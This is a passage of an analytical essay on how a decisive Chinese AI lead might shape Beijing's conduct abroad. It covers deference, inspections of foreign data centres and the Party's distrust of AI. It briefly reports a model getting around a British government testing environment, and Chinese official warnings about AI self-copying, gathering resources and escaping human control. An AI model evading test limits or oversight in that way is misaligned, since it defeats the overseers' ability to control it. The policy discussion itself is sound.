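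The example assumes that AI cuts both costs by the same proportion, which is doubtful. AI could make surveillance almost free, but an occupier would still have to run a foreign country's schools, manage its debts and respond to its floods. If AI cut the cost of deference by 80% but the cost of export only by half, export would be worth 3 and deference 5.6. Robots that could do most physical work would help close that gap.

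The numbers are also based on Beijing being a single decision-maker dealing with one country. In practice, Beijing could demand deference from most governments and impose its system on a few that mattered more, such as a neighbour whose democracy it had come to fear.

### Would a safer Party lose interest?

The last row of the table reflects a more hopeful possibility, that AI could remove the Party's reason for interfering abroad. This could happen if the Party interferes mainly because it fears revolution at home. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could eliminate practically every threat that has brought down dictators. The Party could then let its citizens admire Taiwan's elections, since their admiration could no longer lead to revolution. Beckley and Brands' "democracy prevention" argument would lose most of its force, because democracy abroad would no longer threaten the Party's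 rule.

Some writers on the long-term future of AI go further and suggest that the Party might relax at home. A government only needs to punish jokes about it if they could grow into a movement. If drones could stop any violent uprising before it spread, leaders might tolerate complaints and even protests. But this freedom would be worth less if nothing people said could change who governed them, and secure dictators have rarely chosen to loosen their control.

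This hope requires the Party's leaders to feel safe, as well as to be safe from a popular revolt. Stalin had no organised opposition after 1945 and had just won the largest war in history, yet in 1950 he had two officials executed who had run Leningrad during its siege. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against his own colleagues in 1966, 17 years after the Party had defeated its main rival, and China's head of state died in detention. Both men feared people close to them more than they feared a popular revolt. AI could make this fear worse, because whoever controlled the systems that protected the leader could also replace him.

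The Party might also continue to fear Washington, unless China's lead was very secure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He does not speak for the American government, but a Chinese official who believes that America wants to overthrow the Party could treat his words as strong evidence. If the United States might catch up and attempt this, Beijing would have reason to use its lead while it lasted.

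### A Party that distrusts its own AI

The Party might also fear AI itself. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, argued this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025). Shih thinks the Party puts keeping power ahead of good policy, and guards more power than it needs to survive. For example, if a better approach to public health would make scientists more independent, the Party may reject it and accept the extra deaths.

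Shih says Chinese leaders fear that a hostile actor abroad or an ambitious one inside the Party could use powerful AI against them. He pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top leadership who oversees science and technology. In Shih's summary, Ding said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to place people in companies and government agencies who can stop an AI system. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has a person or team who can shut down its service, because every major Chinese internet company has one. They might use that power if, for example, a flood of AI-made content about Falun Gong spread too fast for the censors.

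Official Chinese documents now discuss AI systems that nobody controls. A framework issued in September 2024 under China's internet regulator said that future AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A new version a year later added the danger of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to ensure they could block improper behaviour and recover from it. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese models pose this danger too. In August Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government testing environment.

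The clearest warning came in November in the Party magazine *Qiushi*. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals people had not intended and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* prints what the Party wants its officials to read, so the article shows that the idea has become respectable in Beijing, but not how much growth or military power Xi would give up to reduce the risk.

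So far the Party has given up little. Shih says it will keep investing heavily in AI and help DeepSeek get chips. In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, the American commentator Richard Hanania predicted more restraint. He noted that China had jailed He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, instead of using the technique to create a more intelligent population. Hanania thought officials tend to copy what their foreign counterparts consider appropriate, and that Beijing might regulate AI heavily unless American talk of a race persuaded it to join one. Two years later, China has introduced AI rules and is also racing to develop the technology.

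This caution would most likely reduce China's chances of getting a decisive lead at all. Such a lead would probably require AI systems to do research quickly and largely by themselves, and a nervous Party would want to interrupt that. Shih expects the Party to keep people checking AI-generated content even when the AI seems reliable. A rival that skipped these checks could move faster.

If China got the lead anyway, caution about AI might still affect how it used the technology abroad. If Beijing stationed a robot police force in another country, the official in charge would command thousands of armed machines that never questioned an order, far from the capital. The Party has long worried about generals with personal armies, and it keeps political officers throughout its forces to watch them. It might prefer to leave foreign policing to foreign governments, which could not seize power in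 Beijing. Distrust of AI would then favour seeking deference from other governments and supporting friendly regimes over ruling directly.

But much of what Beijing does abroad needs no dangerous AI. Quite a limited model can read exiles' posts or look for banned phrases in a newspaper, and people can check its work. Shih's argument therefore gives no reason to think Beijing would stop monitoring a dissident in Toronto. The rules that *The Straits Times* describes deal with people losing control of AI, not with the use of AI for surveillance.

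Beijing has accepted one limit that directly affects other countries. In late 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* In September 2026 a Chinese diplomat at the UN urged governments to be careful with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. China gives up little by taking these positions while it is behind, since they would restrain the United States at least as much. Whether China kept them after taking the lead would be a better test of its commitment.

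### Inspectors in other countries' data centres

Fear of AI could also lead a China focused on its own region to act all over the world. Chile's democracy and navy pose little threat to the Party, but distance would not stop a system trained in a Chilean data centre from breaking into Chinese power stations, ending China's lead or escaping everyone's control. A leader who cared only about China and its neighbours could therefore still decide that no foreign laboratory should build such a system.

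Chinese officials already see foreign AI as a security problem. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Qing Yuan argues that AI's risks cross borders and that no single country can contain them. These views could easily lead China to demand a say in what AI other countries build.

To enforce a limit, Beijing would need to know where advanced chips were and what people were doing with them. It could require chipmakers to report their sales, put inspectors or monitoring software in large data centres and watch for unexplained use of electricity. It would also need a penalty for governments that refused, such as cutting off Chinese AI services, disabling their computers or destroying their data centres. Chip factories would be easier to police than training methods, because very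 few companies can make the most advanced chips and they depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while a clever training method can be sent by email.

The fullest description of such a regime comes from Aschenbrenner, who puts the United States in charge. Once an American victory was certain, he wanted Washington to offer China and other rivals a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on building their own, ultimately backed by American military power. No Chinese leader has publicly proposed such a deal with Beijing in charge. Qing Yuan opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country and says no state should put its own security above that of others. But those views come from a country that the United States is trying to hold back with controls,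 and they could change if China had an AI lead to protect.

The United States leads in AI by only months, yet it has already begun to police computing power abroad. Its November 2026 rules restrict which Chinese customers data centres in other countries may serve. Malaysia and its neighbours did not have to change their political systems to comply. If the United States tries to control chips worldwide with so small a lead, a dominant China, with more to protect, could easily do the same.

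There is a longer record of attempts to control nuclear weapons. Washington pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it was a dictatorship, and made Taiwan close one in 1988, when it was moving towards democracy. It left both governments in place. But in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and replaced its government. A policy of controlling one technology can end in regime change if the enforcer doesn't believe a government's denials. An enforcer would have many reasons to doubt denials about AI, because the same data centre can run a hospital's records and train AI for weapons.

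This route depends on a lead strong enough for Beijing to stop others from catching up, but not so safe that it can ignore them. The danger would therefore be greatest early on, when rivals might still catch up and some still had nuclear weapons. The strongest objection is that Beijing might find it easier to stay ahead than to search the world for hidden computers. It could also offer other countries cheap access to its AI, so that fewer would want to build a rival.

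A strict inspection regime that left governments in place would still count as deference, but it would be far more intrusive than a ban on meeting the Dalai Lama. A government might have to monitor its own scientists, open its companies' records to Chinese inspectors and give up defences that depended on advanced AI. Without those defences, it would also find it much harder to resist Beijing's next demand.

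### What a Chinese lead would mean for everyone else

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a writer who was a citizen of neither country asked what life would be like for a foreigner under AI controlled by either government. (AGI means AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks.)

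Defenders of an American lead replied that China's censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions. They also thought that courts, journalists and elections could stop an American leader who misused AI, and that more people in the United States were working on how to control very powerful systems. One participant preferred China because its government seemed more likely to share the wealth AI created. Another answered that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and has been reluctant to hand out money even in a downturn.

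Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether anyone can control such AI. If nobody can, the winner's political values matter little, and it would be better for the most cautious country to lead. On that assumption, some writers find Shih's account of the Party oddly comforting, because a government obsessed with power has a strong reason to stop AI from taking it. If people can control the AI, the same obsession becomes the problem. One argument is that a Chinese-led world might be prosperous and fairly peaceful but would leave a few leaders to decide what everyone else could become, with no way to correct their mistakes.

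Others question whether China would try to run the world. They distinguish three fears: that China would overthrow foreign governments, that its success would inspire imitation, and that its own regime would become impossible to remove. The last would be terrible for many Chinese people, but it would not necessarily change how other countries are governed.

Many of the protections people hope for from an American lead in AI apply mainly to Americans. A Kenyan cannot vote in the United States or China, and American courts give foreigners abroad little help against American surveillance. She could benefit if voters in the leading country disliked foreign wars or if its newspapers exposed abuses overseas, though China's system offers much less of either. But her own government's freedom to refuse the leading country's demands would matter more to her, and a decisive lead by either country would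 take that freedom away.

Imitation would be harder to resist, because it might be popular. Drexel notes that Britain's industrial strength spread its law, language and institutions across the world, though the British also imposed many of them by force. If AI made China very rich while democracies struggled, some countries might copy its censorship or its control of the courts without pressure from Beijing. Drexel doubts that values spread so automatically. Americans designed the internet to be open, and China used it to build the most sophisticated censorship system in history. Other countries could similarly adopt Chinese AI and keep their elections. A country that copied China and regretted it could change back, as long as its voters could still remove the government.
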